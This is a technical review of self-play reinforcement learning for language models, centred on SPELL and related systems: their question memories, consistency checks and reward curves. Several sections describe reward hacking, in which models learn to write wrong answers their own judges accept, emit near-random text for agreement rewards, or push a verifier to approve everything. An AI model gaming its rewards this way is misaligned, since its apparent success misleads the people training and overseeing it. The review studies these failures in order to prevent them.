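# Safeguards for stable self-play training of language models: memory, prompts, consistency checks and rewards

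## How a language model trains on its own questions, and how that goes wrong

Self-play training is a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model writes its own practice questions and, in many systems, also marks its own answers. In reinforcement learning, a program assigns each output a number, called the reward, and an update then changes the model's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers usually start with a set of questions with known answers and use a short program to mark the model's answers. Self-play training does not use such a set. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-play as training in which the model generates its own tasks or opponents, and includes systems that start with only a pretrained model.

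Self-play is older than language models. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who had won. When a language model generates and answers a question about a company's annual report, no such rules determine whether the answer is right. Something else has to judge it, and in the more ambitious systems the model itself does. Chen and colleagues attribute the typical failures of self-improving systems, including loops that confirm their own mistakes, to weak evaluation of this kind.

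Researchers accept the risk because human marking is expensive and, for long documents, unreliable. On the longest texts in LongBench-V2, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, people answered 25.1% of the questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites that figure as a reason to do without human labels. Its system, also called SPELL, comes from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba and trains a model to answer questions about long documents for which no human has written questions. It is a convenient example because a single model plays every role and its developers tested the effect of removing several parts one at a time.

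### One pass through the loop

A pass starts with a cluster of related documents and a task type: an open question, a calculation from a financial report, or a multiple-choice question. The same model then plays three roles in turn, and only the prompt changes.

The questioner reads five documents from the cluster and writes a question and a reference answer. For open questions, the prompt specifies a reference answer of at most 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because short answers are easier to compare. After the first success on a cluster, the questioner also receives up to three of its recent questions so it can avoid repeating them.

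The responder first tries the question without any documents. If it succeeds, SPELL discards the question, because the model evidently didn't need to read anything to answer it. Otherwise the responder receives the whole cluster, including documents the questioner never saw, which act as distractors, and writes eight answers. Each answer is a rollout, meaning one sampled output for a given prompt. The rollouts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.

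The verifier then compares each answer with the reference answer, without reading the documents. It returns a yes or a no eight times for each answer, so five yeses make a majority. An answer earns a reward of 1 if the majority accepts it, or if a text-matching rule called cover exact match finds the complete reference answer inside it. Otherwise the reward is 0. The verifier is needed because the rule alone would reject "twelve per cent" when the reference answer is "12%".

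One question therefore produces eight answers and 64 judgments. The question, answers and judgments can all earn rewards. A judgment earns a reward when it matches the verifier's majority judgment, and the questioner earns the most when about half of the eight answers succeed. SPELL then discards most of the judgments, which would otherwise dominate training. It keeps roughly one sample in eight overall and updates the model on those. The updated model plays all three roles in the next pass.

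An answer counts as correct if it agrees with a reference answer that the model wrote itself and nobody has checked. If the questioner misread a table, the responder earns a reward for misreading it in the same way. The roles also share parameters, so an update can make the verifier slightly more lenient. The next round of rewards is then slightly more generous, and the responder trains on those rewards. Errors can therefore compound in a way that they cannot when a fixed program marks the answers.

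### From rewards to an update

A reward of 1 means little in isolation. If all the answers to a question earn 1, the question was easy, and if only one does, that answer deserves attention. Yang and colleagues make the comparison with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same prompt. The score is the advantage:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

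A positive advantage makes the tokens of that answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.65, and the seven wrong answers get about −0.38 each. A rare correct answer therefore affects the model much more than each of the common wrong ones.

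When all eight rewards are 1, or all eight are 0, every reward equals the mean. The numerator and the standard deviation are then both zero, so the advantage is undefined and SPELL drops the group from the batch. The model learns nothing from such a question, however much computation went into answering it. It learns only a little when nearly all or nearly none of the answers succeed. For a success rate p, the average size of the advantage in a group is 2√(p(1−p)), which is 1 when half the answers succeed, 0.66 when one in eight does, and zero when all or none do. This is why the questioner is rewarded for questions of middling difficulty.

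Some systems reward an answer for matching the other answers in its group instead of a reference answer. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Survive or Collapse* that once all the answers in a group agree, the reward is at its maximum and the gradient, the signal that drives the update, vanishes. This happens whether the shared answer is right or wrong, so a model that has settled on a wrong answer in this way gets no push to change it.

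The questioner writes only one question per pass, so it has no group of rewards to be compared with. SPELL instead compares its reward with the other questioner rewards in the same batch. Many reinforcement learning setups also penalise the model for drifting away from its original behaviour, but SPELL sets this penalty to zero, following other work that found training explores more and converges faster without it. The objective therefore has no term that keeps the model near its starting point, so the other safeguards have to do that.

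### What SPELL gained

Yang and colleagues trained twelve open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on six benchmarks. DocMath tests calculations from financial reports, LongBench-V2 has multiple-choice questions about long texts, and the other four (Frames, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue) require combining facts from several passages. Each model grades its own answers during training, but in the final test a free-form answer is accepted if it contains the correct answer or if gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judges it equivalent.

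Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that has already had conventional instruction training. SPELL's self-play training raised its average score from 38.2 to 47.2 with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. All the SPELL experiments that remove a component use this model, so their scores can be compared with 47.2 for the full method and 38.2 for no self-play training.

The average is the mean of four columns, one of which pools HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. That pooled column rose by 18.0 points, against 7.4 on DocMath, 6.4 on Frames and 4.2 on LongBench-V2, so it accounts for half of the average gain. A change that mainly hurts the three pooled tests will look like a large loss overall.

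SPELL also compares self-play with a stronger baseline than the untrained model. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much stronger model, wrote about 3,000 questions and answers over the same documents, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on this fixed set with ordinary rule-based rewards. It scored 45.9. Self-play scored only 1.3 points higher, so its main advantage for a model of this size is that it doesn't need a stronger model to write the questions. Self-play's lead is larger for models that are already good. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, gained 2.0 points from SPELL and nothing from the fixed set. Models without instruction training gained the most, with Qwen2.5-14B improving by 14.4 points.

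Two details of the setup make small differences in scores hard to interpret. Each score averages eight sampled answers per question, which reduces the effect of chance in answering but not in training, since all eight answers come from the same trained model. The training was also short. Each step took about seven minutes and the whole run took about eight hours on eight A100 processors, so the model received roughly seventy updates.

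### Hacking, collapse and plateau

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task any better. Collapse means true accuracy falls to the starting model's level or below. A plateau is milder and means accuracy stops improving although training continues. Papers often treat these as the same problem, partly because one can lead to another, but in experiments they can occur separately.

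Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced hacking without collapse. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. It then trained on those verdicts by direct preference optimization, which makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94. Accuracy measured against the solutions barely changed, from 0.209 to 0.202, so the model had only become better at writing wrong answers that its judge would accept.

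The size of that effect depends partly on the setup. Zhou had the model answer in a format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning, to keep its accuracy low and leave many wrong answers for training to act on. When the model could reason normally and started at 84% accuracy, its pass rate and accuracy differed by only 0.086 after training.

In other experiments, the hacking ends in collapse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for agreeing with the most common of its own 32 answers. At first this worked well, and on two of three training sets it matched training on the true answers. On the third, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell steeply, just as the reward jumped. The model was now writing near-random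 text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, which earned the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a reward based on a model's answers to questions about a solution. Late in training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept climbing, because the model had found ways to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions.

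In these experiments the model marked its own answers, but the problems came from existing datasets, so they test only half of the self-play loop. Adding a questioner, which writes the problems, creates another way for training to collapse. Pu and colleagues trained a model to write short Python programs and then predict what they print. Before this training, the model got about 14% of its test questions right. In one run, the rewards came from executing the programs rather than from the model's own verdicts, but any task the system could parse went into the training data. Accuracy fell to 0.2%. The questioner had drifted towards programs whose output changes from one execution to the next or depends on how the machine displays decimals, and the responder could learn nothing useful from them. The model collapsed even though the responder's reward was as accurate as the task allowed. One could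 call this reward hacking by the questioner, since its reward rises as the responder fails.

Training can plateau even when nothing goes wrong. In a stable run of the same experiment, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until step 440 while it reworked old problems, and then stopped improving. Fewer than 1% of the questioner's late proposals passed the strict filter. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) write that self-play systems without outside guidance normally plateau early and sometimes then decline. They also describe diversity collapse, in which the questions grow more and more alike. Accuracy may still be rising while this happens.

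SPELL reports similar problems in exploratory runs. The questioner stagnated, proposing similar and trivial questions about the same document. The responder earned rewards for fragments such as "The answer is" because the matching rule then in use accepted pieces of a reference answer. The verifier, when trained only on its own majority votes, eventually approved everything. SPELL describes each failure in a few sentences, without curves or counts, so it is hard to know how often the failures occurred, how severe they were, or whether accuracy ended up below its starting level.

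### Measuring the failure

A rising reward is consistent with all of this, so researchers need something else to look at. The most direct measure is the gap between the reward a model assigns itself and its true accuracy. Zhou breaks it down as follows:

gap = (share of wrong answers × rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers) − (share of right answers × rate at which the judge rejects right answers)

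Before training, the judge in the arithmetic experiment accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. It therefore passed 72% of all answers, though only 21% were right. Training then raised its acceptance of wrong answers to about 91%. The formula also shows that the gap between pass rate and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers. By fooling its judge, a model that is right 84% of the time can gain at most 16 percentage points, while one that is right 21% of the time can gain up to 79. The room for hacking is therefore greatest on tasks the model is still bad at, which are also the tasks where self-play is most attractive.

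Pu and colleagues track the same gap for rewards based on agreement. In their unfiltered runs with such a reward, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that the answers agreed completely and were almost all wrong. The gap can also give early warning. When they let one in twenty invalid tasks through the filter, the gap grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the validation questions hardly moved (0.674 to 0.668).

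The drawback is that the measure needs true answers. Pu and colleagues could get them by running the program. But when SPELL's questioner makes up a question about a set of web pages, no independent answer exists, so somebody would have to supply one.

Measuring question difficulty also requires an outside reference. If the responder's success rate on new questions falls, the questions may be harder, the responder may be worse, or the reference answers may be wrong. To hold the responder constant, Yang and colleagues gave questions from different stages of training to another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, had gpt-oss-120b judge the results, and used the failure rate as the measure of difficulty. This rate rose over training with the full system. But the method cannot easily distinguish hard questions from flawed ones, because an outside model will also "fail" a question whose reference answer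 is wrong. Yu and colleagues addressed this by having Gemini-2.5-Pro write new reference answers before a fixed 8-billion-parameter model attempted the questions.

Rising difficulty can still be misleading. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, question difficulty increased both for their own system and for R-Zero, an earlier self-play system with no human examples. But R-Zero's questions also became much longer, and the researchers attribute most of the added difficulty to length rather than to deeper reasoning. The variety of word pairs in its questions fell from 35 to below 20 on their scale within 50 steps, then recovered, apparently only because longer questions contain more word pairs. It therefore helps to check difficulty together with length and variety, and ideally to read a sample of the questions as well.

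SPELL's developers tracked how often the verifier's majority vote disagreed with the text-matching rule. This would expose a verifier that approves everything, since the rule would still reject some answers. Disagreement started higher on open questions than on financial calculations, and it fell for both during training. The decline is only partly reassuring, because the verifier should disagree with the rule when the rule rejects a correct paraphrase. Disagreement can also fall because the questioner has moved towards questions with easily matched answers, and Yang and colleagues suggest that something like this happened. The decline alone therefore doesn't show whether the verifier got better or the answers got easier to match.

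### What it means for a component to be needed

Yang and colleagues conclude from their exploratory runs that the history memory, prompt templates, consistency checks and strict matching rule are "essential to mitigate reward hacking and ensure stable self-evolving". Claims like this are common in the self-play literature. They can mean that a component raises the final score, that it prevents a particular hack, or that training collapses without it, and evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

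Researchers can show that a component raises the score by training the system with and without it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results. This is called an ablation, and most papers include a table of them. Yu and colleagues report that removing any one of three parts of their system lowers the mathematics score by 1.9 to 3.0 points. In SPELL's ablations of the questioner and the verifier, the drops range from 0.4 to 4.6 points. The larger drops are probably real. To confirm the smaller ones, the researchers would need to repeat the training several times, since two runs of an identical system can easily differ by a few tenths of a point. An ablation also doesn't show why the score fell. The missing component may have blocked a hack or just improved the practice material.

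Testing a claim about a hack requires measuring the hack itself, because final accuracy can miss it. In Zhou's results, accuracy was practically the same before and after training. Zhou kept the training method and the data fixed and changed only the source of the reward. When the reward came from the judge, the judge's inflation grew by 0.14. When it came from an exact match with the true answer, the inflation changed by less than 0.01 over three repetitions, and accuracy rose by 0.03. This is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the hacking. The same design would work for a memory or a consistency check, by counting repeated questions, or wrong answers that the verifier accepts, with and without the component.

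The claim about collapse is the strongest and needs the most evidence: the starting model's accuracy, measurements throughout training, and a run long enough for the collapse to occur. The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on competition problems looked healthy for at least its first 400 updates. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* found its late drop only by training far past the point where validation accuracy levelled off. The same extended runs showed that including true answers for 1% of the prompts was enough to prevent the drop.

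Varying the rest of the system also helps, because a component may be essential in one configuration and make no difference in another. Pu and colleagues tested their filter, which admits a program only if it runs and prints the same output twice, alongside different rewards for the questioner and the responder. They ran seven of the eight possible combinations. On Python, the three runs with the filter reached accuracies of 0.67 to 0.71. Without it, accuracy fell from 0.14 to below 0.01 in all four runs, whatever the rewards. They then repeated the seven runs in a small artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one value. Without the filter, accuracy still fell from 0.53 to 0.38 and 0.18 when the responder's reward came from agreement, but it stayed close to its starting level when the reward came from the true value. The filter was therefore needed on Python partly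 to ensure that tasks had a single definite answer, which the artificial language guarantees by design.

SPELL's ablations are relevant but do not meet this standard. The lowest score in its questioner and verifier ablations is 42.6, from the version with the questioner frozen at its initial state. That is 4.6 points below the full system but 4.4 above the untrained model. No version in that table collapsed by the definition used here. However, the runs lasted only about seventy updates, and some of the reduced versions would quite possibly have failed later, even though each update covers more questions than in the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues.

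## Memory of earlier questions

The questioner model has no access to its earlier questions unless the system puts them in the prompt. Training also makes the kinds of questions that earned high rewards more likely, so the same documents tend to produce the same question again. Several systems therefore keep a record of old questions. They use it in three ways, all of which researchers call memory.

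SPELL puts some old questions into the questioner's prompt. R-Diverse, a system for mathematics, lowers the questioner's reward when a new question resembles an old one, but never shows it the old questions. In replay, the responder trains on old questions again to keep practising skills that the current questions no longer cover. A system can combine these three uses, although replay repeats questions on purpose while the other two discourage repetition.

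### SPELL's history memory

SPELL keeps a separate, initially empty memory for each of its 6,450 document clusters. After the first pass on a cluster, SPELL stores the question, the five documents it was based on and its reference answer if the question is solvable, meaning that at least one but not all of the responder's eight answers earn a reward. Each memory holds up to three entries, and a fourth replaces the oldest.

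When the cluster comes up again, SPELL makes a new draw of five documents and adds everything in the memory to the prompt. A full memory can add fifteen documents to the five just drawn, although the draws overlap. SPELL's clusters of general texts average 20 documents, and four independent draws of five from a cluster that size would cover about 14 different documents. The questioner can then connect facts that never appeared together in an earlier prompt.

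The old questions also set a minimum difficulty, because the prompt presents them as simple examples and calls for a harder one. In principle this minimum rises during training, as each new question replaces an easier one. But SPELL does not enforce it. The questioner's reward depends on the format, on whether the question needs the documents and on the responder's success rate. It does not depend on whether the question differs from the examples, so the questioner can ignore them without losing reward as long as its question is of middling difficulty.

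The system probably uses its memory less often than this description suggests. With batches of 128 questions and roughly seventy updates, a run produces about 9,000 questions, or an average of 1.4 per cluster. If the system draws clusters at random, as its published algorithm does, roughly half of the questions come from clusters whose memory is still empty, and only about one in twenty comes from a cluster whose memory is full. These are rough estimates from the published settings, but at these rates difficulty has little opportunity to increase step by step within a cluster.

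### Stagnation and the ablation

In exploratory runs without the memory, the questioner stagnated on similar, trivial questions. Yang and colleagues explain this as an attempt to maximise the responder's success rate. That doesn't quite fit the finished system, where a question gets no reward if all eight answers are correct, but the exploratory runs may have used a different reward. In the finished system, the reward for middling difficulty should already deter trivial questions, and the memory adds a deterrent to similar ones.

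To test the memory, the researchers removed it from the finished system and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again:

| Version | DocMath | Frames | Three pooled multi-hop tests | LongBench-V2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-play training | 38.4 | 40.3 | 45.1 | 29.0 | 38.2 |
| SPELL without history memory | 45.6 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 30.8 | 44.3 |
| Full SPELL | 45.8 | 46.7 | 63.1 | 33.2 | 47.2 |

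Without the memory, the average score falls by 2.9 points. About three-quarters of that drop comes from the pooled multi-hop tests, where the score falls by 8.9 points, half of what self-play training had added. Scores fall by 0.2 points on DocMath, 0.1 on Frames and 2.4 on LongBench-V2, where the drop corresponds to about twelve of 503 questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the memory and the questioner's updates have "a broad impact rather than task-specific effects", but in their own table the memory's effect looks task-specific.

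The score on Frames hardly changed, although Frames also consists of multi-hop questions and the memory encourages such questions by bringing more documents into the prompt. The pooled column falls in all eight of SPELL's questioner and verifier ablations, including some in which Frames rises, so it may be the score that reacts most to any change in training.

Without the memory, the prompt loses the old questions, the documents stored with them and the request for a harder question all at once, because SPELL uses a different template when a cluster has no history. A run with the extra documents but without the old questions would show how much the wider context contributes. Another run could keep the request for a harder question and leave out the examples. Without such runs, it is unclear how much each part contributes to the 2.9 points.

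The other evidence is that question difficulty, as judged by outside models, became erratic without the memory instead of rising. This fits poorly with stagnation, which would produce a run of easy questions and so keep difficulty low and flat. Difficulty did stay flat in the run with a frozen questioner. Yang and colleagues don't report how many questions were repeated with or without the memory, so their ablation doesn't test whether the memory prevents repetition, which is its purpose.

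These results support calling the memory "helpful on some tasks" much better than they support calling it "essential". Without the memory, the model still finished 6.1 points above its starting score, two-thirds of the full gain. The memory could matter more in a longer run, since each cluster would come up more often and the questioner would have more chances to repeat itself.

### Repetition from one iteration to the next

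Longer training has been studied mainly in mathematics. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Zero, the earlier system whose questions grew longer as they grew harder. R-Zero trains two separate copies of one model, a questioner and a responder. In each iteration, it trains the questioner while the responder stays fixed, then trains the responder on a new set of questions.

R-Zero already penalises repetition, but only within a batch. It groups the batch's questions by BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share, and subtracts a penalty from each question's reward:

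batch penalty = number of questions in the group ÷ number of questions in the batch

If 32 of 128 questions are near copies, each of them loses 0.25, which is half the maximum reward for difficulty. The questioner can avoid this penalty by spreading each batch over several topics. It can then reuse the same topics in the next iteration without penalty, because the calculation covers only the current batch. It can also alternate between topics, writing number theory puzzles in one iteration, sequence problems in the next, and then number theory again.

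Li, He and colleagues found that R-Zero's batch penalty fell during training while its questions became more similar to those from earlier iterations. They had GPT-4o compare new questions with their three nearest predecessors, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. They told it to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same core method or if the case was doubtful, so the percentages are more useful for comparing systems than as absolute measures of repetition.

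R-Diverse adds a memory bank that persists across iterations. It holds the questions from all earlier iterations on which between 30% and 80% of the responder's answers agreed. R-Diverse represents each question by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items. It then measures the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each new question it calculates s_max, the highest similarity to any stored question, and s_mean, the average similarity to all of them:

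memory penalty = 0.5 × max(0, s_max − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, s_mean − 0.25)

questioner's reward = difficulty reward − batch penalty − memory penalty

The s_max term penalises copying a single stored question. The s_mean term penalises a question in a heavily used area, even if it has no close match there. If the questioner copies a stored question exactly, s_max is 1. If the copy's average similarity to the bank is 0.45, the memory penalty is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. Even with the maximum difficulty reward of 0.5, the copy keeps only 0.15 before the batch penalty. A new kind of question on which 70% of the answers agree keeps its full difficulty reward of 0.3. The memory penalty therefore reduces the reward for copying, but a copy can still earn a positive reward.

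R-Diverse gives its questioner the same prompt as R-Zero does, so the questioner can learn which areas to avoid only from its rewards. SPELL shows its questioner the old questions but doesn't reward it for departing from them.

R-Diverse also changes the similarity measure so that it compares how questions are solved. A code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns each question into a short Python function that solves it. The numbers become default arguments, and words such as "apples" become neutral variables. A second model then embeds the code. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits is close to one about cars and their wheels, because similar equations solve both. R-Diverse uses this measure for both the batch penalty and the memory penalty.

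With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, R-Diverse raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 52.6 in five iterations. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 after three iterations, then fell to 42.9, close to its starting score. The share of R-Diverse's questions that counted as repeats under the strict instructions was still 53%, down from 59%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse raised the average from 49.2 to 56.5, while R-Zero fell from a peak of 54.7 to 53.1, still well above its starting score.

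The ablations used the smaller model. Removing both memory penalties lowered the score by 2.7 points, and removing only one of them lowered it by about 2.0. Removing the code-based comparison lowered it by 2.1. Replay fills 30% of the responder's training set with old questions and their stored majority answers, and removing it lowered the score by 1.4. But when the memory penalties had already been removed, removing replay lowered the score by only another 0.3. This makes sense if the penalties keep moving the questions into new areas and replay stops the responder from forgetting the old ones.

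The weakest of these versions scored 49.6, slightly above R-Zero's best. If the ablation scores come from the fifth iteration, as the full system's score does, either the memory bank or the code-based comparison was enough to avoid most of R-Zero's decline.

Differences of one to three points in the overall average call for caution because the seven tests count equally and two of them, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 problems each. R-Diverse's score on AIME 2025 rose from 6.3 to 16.0 between the third and fourth iterations, then fell to 11.0. That rise alone adds 1.4 points to the overall average, as much as the measured effect of replay.

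A later comparison gives further reason for doubt. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested R-Zero and R-Diverse alongside the researchers' own system, R-Quest. On the same 4-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse's best score in five rounds was 49.8 and R-Zero's was 49.1, a lead of 0.7 points compared with 3.5 in the original paper. The conditions differed, since the untrained model scored 46.2 in this evaluation and 42.6 in the original, and the researchers were promoting a competing system. Still, a result that varies this much between research groups is weak evidence that self-play needs a persistent memory.

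R-Quest weakens the case further because its novelty check covers only the current batch. A frozen copy of the base model compares each question with eight others and checks whether any poses the same kind of task. A single match reduces the questioner's reward to zero. If a fraction p of the other questions are of the same type, the chance of passing is about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. The questioner therefore soon gets little reward for questions of a dominant type.

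R-Quest reached its best mathematics score in the last of ten rounds, 5.8 points above the untrained model. R-Zero finished 11.6 points below it. R-Quest also trains the responder to reject faulty questions, so the result cannot be attributed to the novelty check alone. But its questioner could return to old topics in any round without a penalty, and training did not deteriorate.

### Other ways to use the record

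*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses past tasks as examples, as SPELL does, but chooses them differently. Each programming task consists of a program, an input and its output, and the responder has to work out one of these from the others. The system stores every valid task in a buffer, whether or not it earned the questioner a reward. When the questioner writes a new program, it receives K tasks drawn at random from the relevant buffer and an instruction to produce something different.

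This record goes back to the start of training, whereas SPELL's covers only the last three solvable questions on a cluster. But each prompt includes only K of the N tasks in the buffer, so the chance that a particular task appears is K/N, which shrinks as the buffer grows. The examples therefore can't reliably prevent a specific repeat. They may help instead because they change from one prompt to the next, and varied prompts tend to produce varied programs.

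Absolute Zero also uses the buffer to supply existing programs for tasks in which the responder must reconstruct a program from its inputs and outputs. When the questioner has written too few valid tasks, the system fills the batch by replaying earlier ones from the buffer. The paper's headline result is that the whole system raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average coding and mathematics score from 40.2 to 50.4. This result does not isolate the contribution of the examples.

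A memory can also record the causes of the responder's errors, as in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), where the system uses them to guide the questioner. Questions became harder over the rounds with or without this memory, but with it their length stayed stable, unlike the length of R-Zero's questions. A memory could therefore improve questions without visibly changing their difficulty curve, so SPELL's difficulty curves alone would not reveal such an improvement.

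### When only the names and numbers change

A questioner can satisfy a request for something different by changing only the numbers in an earlier question. For example, if the earlier question was to find the smallest n such that n is divisible by 3, n + 1 by 4 and n + 2 by 5, the questioner can replace those divisors with 5, 7 and 11 and present the result as new. The answer changes, but the method is the same, and the difficulty reward probably stays about the same. Li, He and colleagues found questions like these in their generated data.

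SPELL does not directly prevent the questioner from reusing a template. A question enters its memory only after earning the questioner a positive reward, so the examples in the prompt are also templates that have already worked. The questioner could turn a question about a company's growth in one year into a question about the next year. The prompt's request for a harder question may discourage this, but SPELL never checks whether the new question is harder. Because each cluster has its own memory, the questioner could also use one template on thousands of clusters without seeing it among the examples. Reusing templates does less harm with long documents than in mathematics, since the responder still has to find different figures in a different report.

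A penalty based on shared wording catches only some of these cases. Li, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from R-Zero's fifth round and had GPT-5.6-Sol group them by the mathematical task they posed. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample, yet R-Zero's BLEU method had split the largest type into 22 groups. Such splitting almost cancels the penalty. In a batch of 128 with 44 questions of one type, the penalty on each of the 44 would be 0.34 if they formed a single group, but less than 0.02 if they were split into 22 pairs.

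R-Diverse's code comparison largely discounts names and numbers, so it suits this case well, but it can't detect whether a question makes sense. The paper gives two puzzles about painting a row of houses so that no neighbours match as an example of repetition. With n houses and k colours, there are k(k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ ways to do this, or 1,536 for the first puzzle's ten houses and three colours. The second puzzle has 20 houses and ten colours but also says that each house gets a unique colour, which is impossible if taken literally. The paper treats the two as essentially the same problem, and the code model is instructed to infer the likely meaning of a flawed question and carry on. This is reasonable for spotting repeats, but it means a flawed question can pass as an ordinary one.

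The method also requires a solution that can be written as a program. Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that it may not transfer to subjects that are hard to formalise. It could work for SPELL's financial calculations, where changing the year leaves the program almost unchanged. For open questions about a set of web pages, a model would have to judge whether two questions need the same facts and the same reasoning. R-Quest's judge already does something similar for mathematics, with instructions not to treat a question as a new type if only its numbers or wording have changed. In SPELL, such a judge would need at most three comparisons per question to cover the cluster's memory. Its verdicts could be used in the questioner's reward, and they would also provide the count of repeats that SPELL's ablation lacks.

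## Rewarding the questioner for useful difficulty

A record of old questions discourages repeats but doesn't show which new questions are worth asking. Most self-play systems therefore base the questioner's reward on how often the responder succeeds. The questioner earns little or nothing for a question the responder always or never gets right, and more for one it sometimes gets right. The systems differ in where the reward peaks and how they measure success, and these choices also determine which kinds of faulty question can earn a high reward.

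### Why half right is the target

Suppose the responder has a probability p of answering a question correctly, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is then p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

variance = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. This variance matters because, in group-based training, the model learns from the contrast between better and worse answers to the same question. Eight answers form 28 pairs. If four of the answers are correct, 16 of those pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer. If only one is correct, 7 pairs do, and if all eight are correct, none do.

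The peak is broad, however, and the variance is still three-quarters of its maximum when p is 0.25 or 0.75. The average size of SPELL's advantages falls even more slowly. When p is 0.125, it is 66% of its maximum, compared with 44% for the variance.

Hard questions also lead SPELL to discard more groups of answers. If the probability of success is one in eight, all eight answers fail about 34% of the time, and SPELL then drops the group. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) calls this situation the zero-reward barrier. If the probability is one half, all eight answers get the same result less than 1% of the time.

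Variance measures how much the responder's results differ, not how much it can learn. If the question is how a coin will land, p is 0.5 and the variance is at its maximum, but training doesn't help. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images, raises a similar objection to R-Zero's reward. The reward measures how confused the responder is, but not whether the problem calls for a tool or would help the responder learn to use one.

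### Three reward curves

Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPELL all turn the responder's results into a reward for the questioner. In the formulas below, p is the measured success rate, and a is the share of answers that match the most common answer:

Absolute Zero: reward = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, otherwise 0

R-Zero: reward = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

SPELL: reward = exp(−(p − 0.5)² ÷ (2 × (0.5/3)²)) if 0 < p < 1, otherwise 0

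Under Absolute Zero's formula, the questioner's reward is highest for the hardest task that the responder solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight answers, the questioner receives 0.875 if one is correct and 0.5 if four are. It receives −1 if its proposal has formatting errors or doesn't produce a valid task when Python runs it.

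*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the responder answer each question ten times and treats the most common answer as correct, because the questioner doesn't supply a reference answer. It then subtracts the batch penalty for repetition from the difficulty reward and raises any negative total to zero. A malformed question also gets zero. *R-Diverse* uses the same triangular curve at half the height, so a difficulty reward of 0.5 there corresponds to 1 here. On the scale used here, a batch penalty of 0.25 lowers the reward by a quarter of the maximum.

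Agreement can differ greatly from accuracy. If five of the ten answers make the same mistake, three are correct and two are wrong in other ways, agreement is 0.5. The questioner then earns the full reward, and the responder trains towards the shared mistake. Agreement also can't fall to zero, because even ten different answers give an agreement of 0.1 and a reward of 0.2. When a question has only two possible answers, agreement can't fall below 0.5, so a responder that guesses at random earns the questioner about 0.75 on average.

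SPELL uses a Gaussian with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5/3 (about 0.17). It also gives the questioner a reward of −0.5 for a question that the responder can answer without the documents and −1 for a formatting error.

| Success rate | Variance, as a share of its maximum | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.44 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
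| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.875 | 0.44 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

SPELL rewards its questioner about twelve times as much for a success rate of one half as for one in eight. R-Zero, which uses the agreement rate instead, gives four times as much for one half as for one in eight. Absolute Zero gives less for a success rate of one half than for one in eight. The SPELL and R-Zero rewards fall off faster than the variance does, so the variance argument justifies favoring middle rates, but not so strongly. SPICE, which writes questions from a collection of documents, uses the variance more directly. According to Yu and colleagues, it rewards the questioner when the responder's answers show a particular amount of variance.

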